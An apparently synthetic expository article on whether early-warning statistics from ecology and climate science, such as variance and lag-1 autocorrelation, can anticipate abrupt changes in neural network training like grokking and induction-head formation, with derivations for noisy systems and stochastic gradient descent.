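# Critical slowing down and early-warning statistics in neural network training

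## Sudden changes in training and the idea of a warning before them

Critical slowing down occurs when a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as its stable state loses stability. Ecologists and climate scientists look for it in the fluctuations of lakes, fish stocks and the climate, hoping to detect an abrupt shift before it happens. An early-warning statistic is a number computed from such fluctuations that should change before the shift. The two best known are the variance of the measurements and their lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each measurement and the next. Neural networks also change abruptly during training, and some researchers now ask whether the same statistics change beforehand.

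### Training in outline

A neural network is a mathematical function that contains a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from random weights and a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the right answers on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way, over and over:

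$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ denotes all the weights at step $t$, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

Computing the gradient on all the data takes a lot of computation, so each training step normally uses a small random batch of examples. This is stochastic gradient descent. The gradient on a batch differs a little from the gradient on all the data, and this difference, called gradient noise, disturbs the weights at every step. The noise matters here because a system can recover from these small disturbances quickly or slowly. Many of the experiments on sudden changes use Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight separately, and many also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step.

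The loss can be pictured as a landscape, with the weights as the position and the loss as the height. Second derivatives measure its curvature. With a single weight, there is one second derivative, which is large at the bottom of a ravine and close to zero on a plain. With $n$ weights, the second derivatives form an $n \times n$ matrix, the Hessian, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures along $n$ perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. In a bowl-shaped landscape, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is stable only if every curvature is below $2/\eta$, a limit that *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy* (2025) sets out. Above this limit, the steps overshoot by more each time. Where the curvature is very low, the slope back to the bottom is weak, so a displaced weight returns slowly.

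Experimenters follow a training run by plotting the loss and accuracy on both the training examples and examples held out of training. A network has memorized the training examples if it does well only on those, and has generalized if it does well on both sets.

### Grokking

In most runs the training and held-out curves improve more or less together. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported an exception in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round at 97 as hours do at 12. The network saw half of the possible equations, written in abstract symbols with no hint that they stood for numbers. Accuracy on these came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely moved until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to catch up. The held-out loss rose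 from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and only then began to fall. Power and colleagues called this late generalization grokking.

The length of the wait depends on the setup. When the network had only 25 to 30% of the table in a related task on permutations, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes tested. Weight decay is not necessary, though, since the million-step run on division used none.

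Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a grokked network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network was a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of all pairs. It fitted the training pairs early, and its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The finished network turns each number into a rotation about a circle and adds by combining rotations, at only five frequencies. Knowing this, Nanda and colleagues could compute the loss with only those five frequencies kept, and again with only those five removed. Both measures changed smoothly while test accuracy was on its plateau. The general method grew gradually alongside the memorized answers, and test accuracy jumped afterwards, while weight decay was removing the memorized part.

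Accuracy jumps suddenly, but the weights change gradually. A warning could therefore be possible, but the gradual change also raises the question of whether anything critical, in the technical sense, happens at the moment of the jump. These runs also had no gradient noise, because they computed the gradient on the full training set at every step, so a statistic based on fluctuations would need another source of them.

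### Induction heads

Language models go through a comparable event early in training. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention heads let the prediction at one position draw on earlier positions. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied one type, the induction head, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a passage and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next prediction. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies into each position information about the token just before it, so an ordinary transformer with a single layer cannot form an induction head.

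Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. To measure how much a model gains from a long context, they subtracted its loss at the 500th token of a passage from its loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the gain was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) until roughly 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of the run. Induction heads formed during the same period. The training loss curve had a small bump there, the only place where it was not convex. In a large model, this change is over within the first 1 or 2% of training.

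The event has no obvious external trigger. Olsson and colleagues checked that the window did not coincide with a scheduled change in learning rate or weight decay. A particular stretch of text does not seem responsible either. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the training examples with the most influence on induction heads are spread evenly across the run, and that the heads kept developing even with 95% of the samples in the critical window masked. Here too, gradual changes may underlie the sudden one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, cites controlled experiments in which many heads gradually acquire induction-like behaviour and only their combined effect is sharp.

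### A ball in a valley

The vocabulary for abrupt shifts comes from the study of dynamical systems, and a ball in a valley can illustrate most of it. When the ground shakes lightly, the ball rolls back to the bottom after each push. The bottom is a stable state, and the rate at which the ball returns to it is the restoring rate. The condition that slowly reshapes the valley is the control parameter, for example the harvest rate of a fish stock. A critical transition happens when the control parameter passes a threshold and the system leaves its old state for a different one.

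The ball can leave its valley in two ways. In a continuous, or second-order, transition, the valley flattens first. As the restoring rate falls to zero, the ball wanders further from the middle and finally settles somewhere new. In a discontinuous, or first-order, transition, a ridge separates two valleys, and the ball jumps from one to the other while both can still hold it. The valley it leaves may be as steep as ever at that moment, in which case the fluctuations beforehand look normal and early-warning statistics don't change.

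The size of the jump does not show which of these happened. The fold, the standard model of an overharvested population, has two valleys, and the system ends up far from where it began. If the shaking is light, the ball stays in its valley until the ridge has sunk and the valley has flattened, so slowing down still comes before the jump. Heavier shaking throws the ball over the ridge sooner, perhaps before the valley has flattened much. A steep rise in test accuracy could come from any of these cases.

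The picture has to be adjusted for training, because the loss landscape for a given dataset stays the same and only the network's position on it changes. Training is better pictured as a ball creeping along a valley whose walls get lower further on. Distance along the valley acts as the control parameter, and the curvature across the valley, an eigenvalue of the Hessian, governs the restoring rate. Whether real networks have one slow direction and one softening direction is an empirical question. A few coordinates can at least be enough to describe learning in a small case. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer by 19 summary parameters, and the induction head emerged in much the same way when training could change only three of them. That result leaves open whether any direction softens before the induction head emerges.

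### Warnings that need no model of the system

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a review published in *Nature* in September 2009, made the case that the same statistics might work for very different systems. Scheffer, Bascompte and eight colleagues, from fields including ecology, climate science and economics, argued from the mathematics that the restoring rate falls to zero near a fold whatever the system consists of, so variance and autocorrelation should rise. In their simulated population, raising the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6 increased the standard deviation of the fluctuations from 0.016 to 0.091 and the correlation between successive states from 0.76 to 0.90, while the population was still in its old state.

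Researchers had less evidence from real systems than from models. Experiments with lasers and nerve cells had shown critical slowing down at known thresholds. Autocorrelation had risen before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, including the shift 34 million years ago that left Antarctica under ice. The variance of the brain's electrical signal can rise minutes before an epileptic seizure. But the climate and seizure records all end in a transition, so they can't be used to estimate how often the same statistics rise without one.

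Scheffer and colleagues described several ways the method can fail. A rare extreme event can push a system out of a stable state that had not weakened beforehand, and conditions can change too fast for the system to approach the threshold gradually. The series may be too short to reveal a trend in autocorrelation. False alarms can also arise by chance or because something else in the system, or in the disturbances acting on it, was drifting.

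A warning before a sudden change would be useful to someone training a network. Barez and colleagues point out that if an ability can appear after a little more training, tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one. Olsson and colleagues worried that dangerous behaviour could emerge just as abruptly. Even when the ability is known, its timing is hard to predict. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ten random initializations at each of five sizes of the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared at scattered points in training. It appeared earlier on average in larger models and never appeared in some small ones. Accuracy curves are also of little help in predicting grokking. Xu (2026) notes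 in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to generalize or may never do so.

One could instead work out the mechanism behind an ability and track its development, as Nanda and colleagues did. But they had to analyze a fully trained network before they could define their measures, and nobody can do that for an ability that has not yet appeared. A generic statistic can be computed without knowing which ability will appear. Hennick and Corlouer follow this reasoning in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, using signals computed over a sliding window of training. Researchers still have to choose what to measure, however, and a statistic computed on examples that the new ability does not affect should not be expected to change.

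### Three tests

A statistic proposed as a warning for network training has to rise before the event and not rise when no event follows.

A rise is the easiest of these signs to find and probably the easiest to misread, because almost everything drifts during training. The loss falls, the weights grow or shrink, and the learning rate often follows a schedule. A variance that climbs for one of these reasons is the confounding trend that Scheffer and colleagues had in mind.

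Showing that a rise came before an event requires a definition of the event. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, uses the first time the measured behaviour crosses an absolute threshold. An earlier definition, based on half of each run's own maximum, failed when one run produced a late outlier. The lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and the event. Howe notes that a rule can rank runs perfectly by when the ability arrives and still give no useful warning, because it detects the event as it happens. Barez and colleagues observe that nearly all demonstrations of internal precursors are retrospective: researchers analyse the completed mechanism, derive a measure from it, and then test it on checkpoints saved earlier in training.

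A warning's false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the event in which the alarm still goes off, so it cannot be estimated from a study in which every network groks. Power and colleagues found operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, on which the network never generalized within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, split a modular-arithmetic table between training and validation in a way that preserved the table's symmetry, and validation performance never recovered. For induction heads, Howe trained some transformers with only one layer and others on an artificial language without repetition, which gives an induction head nothing to copy.

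Some of these runs are more informative than others. A run that ran out of steps may have been approaching the event, and Howe treats an alarm on it as legitimate. A harder test is a run in which part of the mechanism forms, such as the previous-token head, but the architecture or data prevents the ability from ever appearing.

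## Why a weakening pull back to equilibrium raises variance and autocorrelation

A short calculation about one noisy variable explains why variance and autocorrelation are expected to rise before an abrupt shift. It assumes that the variable stays close to a stable state, that the control parameter changes slowly, and that the disturbances keep the same strength. Many problems in practice arise because one of these assumptions fails.

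### From a weaker pull to larger fluctuations

Suppose that, without disturbances, a system's state changes at a rate that depends only on the state itself. At a stable state this rate is zero. Close by, the rate is nearly proportional to the displacement and points back towards the stable state, so a straight line can replace the true curve. Mathematicians call this step linearization. Let $x$ be the displacement, let $\lambda$ be the restoring rate, and add random disturbances:

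$$dx = -\lambda x\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

The first term is the pull back to equilibrium. In the second term, $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise, and $dW$ is a random increment with mean zero and variance $dt$, independent from one instant to the next. This equation describes the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, and the three classical predictions follow from it.

Without noise, a displacement $x_0$ decays as $x_0 e^{-\lambda t}$. The recovery time is $1/\lambda$, after which about 37% of the displacement remains.

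For the variance $V$, consider one short interval $dt$. The pull multiplies $x$ by $1-\lambda\,dt$, which takes about $2\lambda V\,dt$ off the variance, and the fresh noise adds $\sigma^2\,dt$. The variance therefore changes at the rate $\sigma^2 - 2\lambda V$ and settles where the two effects balance:

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

For the autocorrelation, take two measurements a time $\Delta t$ apart. The part of the first that survives in the second is $e^{-\lambda\Delta t}$, and everything else in the second is new noise unrelated to the first. So the lag-1 autocorrelation is

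$$\rho = e^{-\lambda\Delta t}$$

As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the recovery time and the variance grow without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1. Scheffer and colleagues get the same behaviour when the disturbances arrive at regular intervals, in which case the variance is that of one disturbance divided by $1-\rho^2$. Gradient descent also moves in discrete steps, which adds a complication that the next section covers.

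Stronger noise (a larger $\sigma$) raises the variance but does not change the autocorrelation, so a rise in both is better evidence of a weakening pull than a rise in variance alone. This evidence is not conclusive, because disturbances that are correlated in time raise the autocorrelation with no change in $\lambda$.

### The fold and other transitions

The simplest equation with a fold is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r - x^2$$

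where $r$ is the control parameter and $x$ now stands for the state itself. For positive $r$ the system has a stable state at $\sqrt r$ and an unstable one at $-\sqrt r$, which plays the part of the ridge between two valleys. The two meet and vanish at $r=0$. The slope of $r - x^2$ at the stable state is $-2\sqrt r$, so $\lambda = 2\sqrt r$. Putting this into the three formulas, with measurements one time unit apart, gives:

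| $r$ | Restoring rate $\lambda$ | Recovery time | Variance, in units of $\sigma^2$ | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.82 |

The variance grows tenfold over the whole approach but only doubles over the first three quarters. This late rise limits how early a warning can be detected in a noisy record.

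At other transitions, the restoring rate $\lambda$ falls in proportion to the distance from the threshold. For example, the pitchfork $dx/dt = -rx - x^3$ has a stable state at zero with $\lambda = r$, so reducing $r$ from 1 to 0.01 cuts $\lambda$ a hundredfold and raises the variance a hundredfold. According to *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026), the variance grows as the distance to the power $-1/2$ at a fold and $-1$ at the pitchfork and two other common types of transition. The exponent could in principle reveal which type is coming, but Masuda found that the fitted exponent varied too much from run to run to try this.

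A rise in variance does not show how large the coming change will be. In *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, Kuehn (2011) uses the term critical transition only for a point where a system drifting slowly along its stable states suddenly starts to move fast. The pitchfork above does not qualify, because for negative $r$ two new stable states grow gradually out of the old one. If the sign of the cubic term is reversed, no stable state remains nearby and the system jumps. In both cases $\lambda$ falls to zero in the same way, so the variance rises beforehand.

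The term critical slowing down comes from the physics of continuous transitions, but ecological collapses look discontinuous. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, reconcile the two by comparing the fold bifurcation to a spinodal, the point at which a state that was already less stable than another stops being stable at all. Slowing down also occurs near a spinodal, unless noise pushes the system out of the old state first.

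The fold equation shows how close the system can get to the transition before noise carries it across. Take $\sigma = 0.05$. At $r=1$ the standard deviation of the fluctuations is 0.025 and the unstable state is 2 units away, or 80 standard deviations. At $r=0.01$ the standard deviation is 0.079 and the distance is 0.2, only about 2.5 standard deviations, so a fluctuation will soon carry the system across. The linear approximation is also poor by then, since the fluctuations cover a good part of the curve. Romano and Kuehn (2018), in *Analysis and Predictability for Tipping Points with Leading-Order Nonlinear Terms*, note that the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck description holds only at a sufficient distance from the transition.

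### Recovery times in a laser

Researchers can measure recovery time directly in a laser. A laser starts to emit light when its pump power passes a threshold, and in theory the restoring rate of the dark state falls linearly to zero as the power approaches that threshold. Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, held the pump power at a series of fixed values. At each value they disturbed the light losses inside the laser 100 times, for a microsecond each, and recorded how long the resulting light pulses lasted. The average duration was longest at the threshold but stayed finite, and individual pulses varied widely there, which Marconi and colleagues attribute to noise.

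These short kicks produced no response far below the threshold, where a warning would be useful. Kicks of 2.5 microseconds did produce a response there, and the response time rose closer to the threshold, peaking at 98% of it.

Marconi and colleagues also raised the pump power steadily. The response was then slowest at a point above the threshold, and a faster ramp moved that point higher. Their formula places it 1.6% above the threshold for the slowest ramp shown and 6.4% above for one four times as fast. A system takes longer than usual to adjust near a threshold, so a control parameter that changes too quickly passes the threshold before the response is slowest.

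An earlier experiment had perturbed the pump power and found no slowing down. Below the threshold, a change in pump power disturbs the energy stored in the laser but not the light field, which is the part that slows.

The same difficulty arises in any system with many variables, because each direction has its own restoring rate and only the softening direction shows the effect. Suppose a measurement adds up 101 independent directions, all with $\lambda = 2$, and one of them softens to 0.2. The variance in that direction grows tenfold, but the variance of the sum grows by only 9%, and its lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.14 to 0.20. *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression* (2026) shows the problem with a simulated pair of variables, one fast and one slow, in which the slow one approaches a fold. Lag-1 autocorrelation tracked the loss of stability when computed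 on the slow variable, and the paper concludes that the method depends on choosing the right quantity to observe. As an alternative, it tests fitting one regression to both variables together and estimating the slowest restoring rate from that. A neural network has millions of weights or more, so a loss curve could hide a softening direction in the same way.

### Variance as a measure of susceptibility

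The variance also indicates how strongly a system would respond to a push. Add a small constant force $h$ to the linear equation, so that the pull becomes $h - \lambda x$. The average of $x$ settles where the two cancel, at $h/\lambda$. The susceptibility $\chi$ is the shift per unit of force, which here is $1/\lambda$, and so

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\chi$$

This proportionality between variance and susceptibility is the fluctuation–dissipation relation for the linear model. In physics, temperature sets the constant of proportionality. In the fold example, the susceptibility rises from 0.5 to 5, the same tenfold increase as the variance. An experimenter can also estimate the restoring rate by applying a small force and measuring the shift. This measurement distinguishes a weaker restoring pull from stronger noise, because doubling $\sigma$ quadruples the variance but leaves the susceptibility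 of the linear model unchanged.

Taken literally, both quantities become infinite at $\lambda = 0$. In a finite system they don't, and the pitchfork shows why. At its threshold the linear pull is gone, but the cubic term still brings the system back:

$$dx = -x^3\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

The long-run distribution of $x$ is proportional to $e^{-x^4/(2\sigma^2)}$, and its variance is about $0.48\sigma$. Romano and Kuehn study systems of one variable in which the leading pull is nonlinear, as it is here, and prove that the fluctuations settle into a well-defined distribution as the system approaches the transition.

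If $x$ is an average over $N$ parts with independent disturbances, $\sigma$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. The fluctuation–dissipation relation still holds at the threshold, because a force $h$ multiplies the distribution by $e^{2hx/\sigma^2}$. It gives a susceptibility of about $0.96/\sigma$, which grows as $\sqrt N$. The peak is therefore finite for any finite $N$ and gets taller as $N$ increases. Physicists look for this growth when they test for a continuous transition, since a single finite peak could have other causes.

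### Estimating the statistics from one record

Researchers usually can't perturb the system and have only a single record of its fluctuations. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) describes the standard procedure for this case and applies it to a simulated harvested population. The researchers raised the harvest rate over 1,000 time steps, and the population collapsed at about step 970. They analysed only the data from before the collapse.

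The record was first detrended by subtracting a smooth curve from it. A drifting average makes neighbouring measurements resemble each other and spreads out the values in a window, so it can be mistaken for slowing down. The stable state drifts in this way as the system approaches the fold. When $r$ falls from 1 to 0.97, the stable state moves by 0.015, but when $r$ falls by the same amount from 0.04 to 0.01, it moves by 0.1, which is more than one standard deviation of the fluctuations in the example with $\sigma = 0.05$.

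Next they slid a window along the record. It was half as long as the record, 485 points, and at each position they computed the standard deviation and the lag-1 autocorrelation of the points inside. The autocorrelation can come from a regression of each value on the one before it:

$$z_{t+1} = a z_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of each value that the previous value does not predict. The slope $a$ estimates $e^{-\lambda\Delta t}$, so $-\ln(a)/\Delta t$ estimates the restoring rate.

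The result is a new series, one value of the statistic per window position, and the last step is to decide whether it rises. The usual measure is Kendall's $\tau$. For $n$ successive values $s_1, \dots, s_n$,

$$\tau = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sign}(s_j - s_i)$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is the number of pairs of values in which the later value is larger, minus the number in which it is smaller, divided by the total number of pairs. A series that always rises has $\tau = 1$, one that always falls has $\tau = -1$, and one without a trend should be near zero. In the simulated collapse, the autocorrelation had $\tau = 0.944$.

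To check whether that number could arise without an approaching transition, Dakos and colleagues fitted a linear model with no transition to the detrended record, simulated 1,000 records from it, and calculated $\tau$ for each. Fewer than about one in a thousand matched the original record's trend in autocorrelation. For the standard deviation the probability was 0.073, which misses the usual 5% threshold, even though the record came from a system that was certain to collapse.

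Choices in the analysis can change whether these statistics appear to rise. If the smooth curve follows the data too closely, subtracting it removes the slow fluctuations along with the drift. Dakos and colleagues found that the standard deviation could then appear to fall as the collapse approached, although the autocorrelation in their record rose for every window and degree of smoothing they tried. Infrequent sampling can also weaken the rise in autocorrelation. In the fold example, with measurements ten time units apart instead of one, the autocorrelation would rise only from practically zero to 0.14, because most disturbances decay between measurements.

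Longer windows can make random fluctuations look like lasting trends, because neighbouring windows share more of their points and their statistics rise and fall together. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, simulated 400 records of a harvested population at a constant harvest rate, so there was no real trend. About 10% of the records reached a certain value of $\tau$ when windows covered 5% of the record, but about 40% reached it when windows covered half. Chen and colleagues recommend a version of the standard trend test that allows for correlation between neighbouring windows. It matched the true spread of $\tau$ well even when the windows overlapped heavily.

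Short windows hold too few points for a stable estimate. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend at least 30 to 50 observations per window. In *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, the researchers sampled slowly warming populations every three days, so a thirty-day window held only ten observations. With that window, many statistics fell over time where theory predicted a rise. The total amount of data also matters. When Chen and colleagues simulated a population with an increasing harvest rate, records of 2,000 points or more gave mostly positive values of $\tau$, but the same records thinned to 200 points gave values spread almost evenly around zero. The trend in these runs was weak because the harvest rate stopped at 1.1, far short of the collapse at 2.6.

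Variance and autocorrelation can also fall as a transition approaches. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe an ecological model in which this happens because the changing conditions narrow the valley instead of flattening it, which strengthens the pull back to equilibrium. A test that checks only for a rise would miss such a transition.

### Using the variance alone

Masuda's study shows most clearly that a high $\tau$ can occur without an approaching transition. One of its simulated systems has a constant restoring rate and steadily growing noise, and never approaches a transition. That system's average $\tau$ for the variance was 0.873, higher than for any of the simulated systems that did approach one.

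Masuda's method uses the shape of the rise in variance to forecast the transition. At each setting of the control parameter, it computes the variance from 100 measurements, then fits a straight line and a power law to the values so far. Theory predicts the power law, which goes to infinity at some future value of the control parameter. The method raises an alarm when the power law fits clearly better at three settings in a row, after a penalty for its extra parameters. The forecast transition point is where the fitted power law becomes infinite.

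In simulations of five systems, with at most 50 settings before the transition, the method raised an alarm in 93 to 100% of runs, depending on the system and the kind of noise. It raised no alarms in 100 runs of the growing-noise system or in 100 runs of a harvested population that responds smoothly and never collapses.

The forecasts of when the transition would come were much weaker. The share that fell within a tolerance band around the true threshold ranged from 21% to 91% across the five systems under standard conditions. Forecasts made from early alarms tended to place the threshold too close. The method also assumes that the control parameter is known, or at least that it advances evenly. With unevenly spaced settings and noise correlated in time, the method still raised an alarm in 99% of runs, but only 32% of the forecasts fell inside the band.

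The noise in Masuda's test made the variance grow linearly, which is the alternative that the method compares against a power law. If the noise grew at an accelerating pace, the power law might well fit better even without a transition. This matters for a network in training, where the strength of the noise can change for many reasons. Masuda did not apply the method to real data, and notes that experimental evidence for a true divergence of variance near a tipping point is limited.

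### Two lakes, one with added predators

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011, *Science*) describes a rare field test with a control. The test used two neighbouring lakes in Michigan, Peter and Paul, which are similar in shape and chemistry and separated only by an earthen dike. Small fish that eat zooplankton (tiny drifting animals) dominated Peter Lake. Largemouth bass, which eat the small fish, dominated Paul Lake, which the researchers left alone as a reference.

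Peter Lake had about 39 adult bass at the start. Carpenter and colleagues added 12 in 2008 and 30 in 2009, and the bass had produced nearly 1,300 young by late August 2009. They expected the bass to suppress the small fish, which would let larger zooplankton multiply and graze down the algae. They sampled Peter Lake and Paul Lake daily over three summers, using chlorophyll to measure algae. By about mid-August 2010, Peter Lake resembled Paul Lake in its small fish, zooplankton and chlorophyll.

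Each day's statistics came from the previous 28 days of chlorophyll readings. Variance in Peter Lake was high for most of 2009 and in early 2010, and at times it was far above that in Paul Lake. The lag-1 autocorrelation was close to 1 from about the end of June to early August 2009, and again in 2010 until late July. These signs first appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. Windows longer than 21 days gave similar patterns, but those shorter than about 20 days gave results too noisy to interpret.

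The second lake makes this stronger evidence than a record that simply ends in a collapse, because both lakes had the same weather, and a hot summer or a storm should have affected both. In each of the three years before the experiment, Peter Lake's chlorophyll varied less relative to its average than Paul Lake's. Carpenter and colleagues also tested for nonlinear behaviour, which simple linear noise should not produce, and found it in Peter Lake ($p = 0.011$) but not in Paul Lake ($p = 0.184$).

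Paul Lake already had the bass-dominated food web that Peter Lake was moving towards, so it shows how such a lake behaves in the same weather, but not what Peter Lake would have done with its small fish and no extra bass. The lead of more than a year is measured to the end of the change, and the young bass were already multiplying by the summer of 2009. Carpenter and colleagues describe the warnings as visible while the transition was under way. They also chose favourable conditions, with a slow push, frequent sampling and a known cause. With one lake of each kind, nobody can say how often the same statistics would rise in a lake whose food web was not about to change.

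## What the same statistics do under stochastic gradient descent

The calculation so far treated time as continuous, so a displaced system returns to its stable state without overshooting. Gradient descent moves in discrete steps and can overshoot, so a stable state can lose its stability when the loss around it becomes too flat, or too steep for the learning rate. Variance can rise in both cases, and many networks spend most of their training close to the steep limit.

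### One weight direction

Take a single direction in weight space with curvature $h$, and let $x$ be the displacement from the bottom of the valley. If the loss is quadratic, it equals $hx^2/2$ and its gradient is $hx$. One step of stochastic gradient descent is then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)\,x_t + \eta\,\xi_t$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\xi_t$ is the gradient noise, with mean zero and variance $s^2$, independent from one step to the next.

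Each step multiplies the displacement by $1-\eta h$ and adds fresh noise that has nothing to do with $x_t$. The lag-1 autocorrelation is therefore the multiplier itself:

$$\rho = 1-\eta h$$

The same step multiplies the variance by $(1-\eta h)^2$ and adds $\eta^2 s^2$. The variance settles where $V = (1-\eta h)^2 V + \eta^2 s^2$, which gives

$$V = \frac{\eta s^2}{h\,(2-\eta h)}$$

*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) contains an equivalent formula, and *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) gives the multidimensional version. When $\eta h$ is small, the formula reduces to the continuous-time result, $\eta s^2/(2h)$.

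Displacements die away only if the multiplier $1-\eta h$ lies between $-1$ and $+1$, so the curvature $h$ has to lie between 0 and $2/\eta$. The variance grows without limit at both ends of this range. As $h$ falls to 0, the autocorrelation tends to $+1$ and the weight wanders slowly along a nearly flat floor. As $h$ rises to $2/\eta$, the autocorrelation tends to $-1$ and the weight jumps across the minimum at every step, landing almost as far away on the other side. Both are cases of critical slowing down, because each step shrinks a displacement by the factor $|1-\eta h|$, which approaches 1 at either limit. Recovery is fastest halfway between the limits, at $h = 1/\eta$, where a single step reaches the minimum.

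With $\eta = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, the limits are 0 and 20:

| Curvature $h$ | Autocorrelation of the weight | Variance of the weight | Mean loss $hV/2$ | Autocorrelation of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.99 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.98 |
| 1 | +0.90 | 0.053 | 0.026 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 19 | −0.90 | 0.053 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 19.9 | −0.99 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.98 |

The continuous-time formula gives a variance of 0.0025 at $h = 19.9$, 200 times too small. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, point out that the stochastic differential equations often used to approximate stochastic gradient descent have no instability at $2/\eta$. Theory borrowed from ecology would describe only the flat limit unless it is corrected for this.

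The weight's variance is the same at curvatures 1 and 19, so only the sign of the autocorrelation distinguishes them, and that sign is easily hidden. If a training log keeps every tenth step, the autocorrelation between neighbouring entries is $(1-\eta h)^{10}$, which is +0.90 at both $h = 0.1$ and $h = 19.9$. Mixing directions can also hide the sign. The sum of a direction with curvature 0.1 and an independent one with curvature 19.9 has zero autocorrelation, although both are very close to a limit.

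### What the loss shows

Experimenters usually record the loss and rarely the displacement along one direction. In this model the mean loss above the minimum is

$$\frac{hV}{2} = \frac{\eta s^2}{2\,(2-\eta h)}$$

As the valley flattens, the weight wanders further, but a given displacement adds less to the loss, and the two effects cancel. The mean loss stays near 0.025 as $h$ falls from 1 to 0.1, while the weight's variance grows almost tenfold. Near the steep limit the effects no longer cancel, and the mean loss rises from 0.5 at $h = 19$ to 5 at $h = 19.9$. If the noise is Gaussian, the standard deviation of the loss is $\sqrt 2$ times its mean, so the variance of the loss also stays nearly flat as the valley flattens and rises near the steep limit.

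The autocorrelation of the loss does rise at the flat limit. With Gaussian noise, it equals the square of the weight's autocorrelation, because the loss depends on $x^2$. Squaring removes the sign, so a loss autocorrelation of 0.98 could mean that a direction has almost no curvature or almost too much for training to remain stable. In ecological records, variance and autocorrelation rising together count as better evidence of a weakening pull toward equilibrium than either rising alone. In this model's loss, the two rise together only near the steep limit.

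Other directions can also hide the softening one in the total loss. A direction with curvature 19.9 contributes 5 to the mean loss, while one whose curvature falls from 1 to 0.1 contributes about 0.025 throughout. The weights, or some quantity that depends on $x$ itself, are therefore better to track when looking for the flat limit.

These results all assume a quadratic loss, which is least accurate near the limits, where the fluctuations are largest. A quartic term would keep the variance finite at $h = 0$, as it did for the pitchfork. The model also assumes independent noise at each step, but most training runs go through the whole dataset before reusing an example, which correlates successive batches.

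### Gradient noise that depends on curvature

The example held the noise variance $s^2$ fixed while the curvature changed. In a network the two are linked, because the same training examples determine both. Suppose that the noise variance in each direction is proportional to the curvature, $s^2 = ch$. The curvature in the denominator then cancels:

$$V = \frac{\eta c}{2-\eta h}$$

The variance no longer diverges at $h = 0$, though it still diverges at $h = 2/\eta$. With $c = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, it falls from 0.053 at $h = 1$ to 0.050 at $h = 0.1$ and stays there as $h$ approaches 0. The autocorrelation is still $1-\eta h$, which tends to $+1$. So a direction that is losing its curvature would show a rising autocorrelation with no rise in variance, and a detector that requires both would miss it.

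Schmid and Murray give a standard argument for this proportionality when the loss is a negative log-likelihood, such as the cross-entropy used to train language models. If the model's probabilities match those of the data, the covariance of the gradient noise is approximately the Hessian divided by the batch size. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) includes a similar theorem, in which the noise variance is proportional to curvature up to constants.

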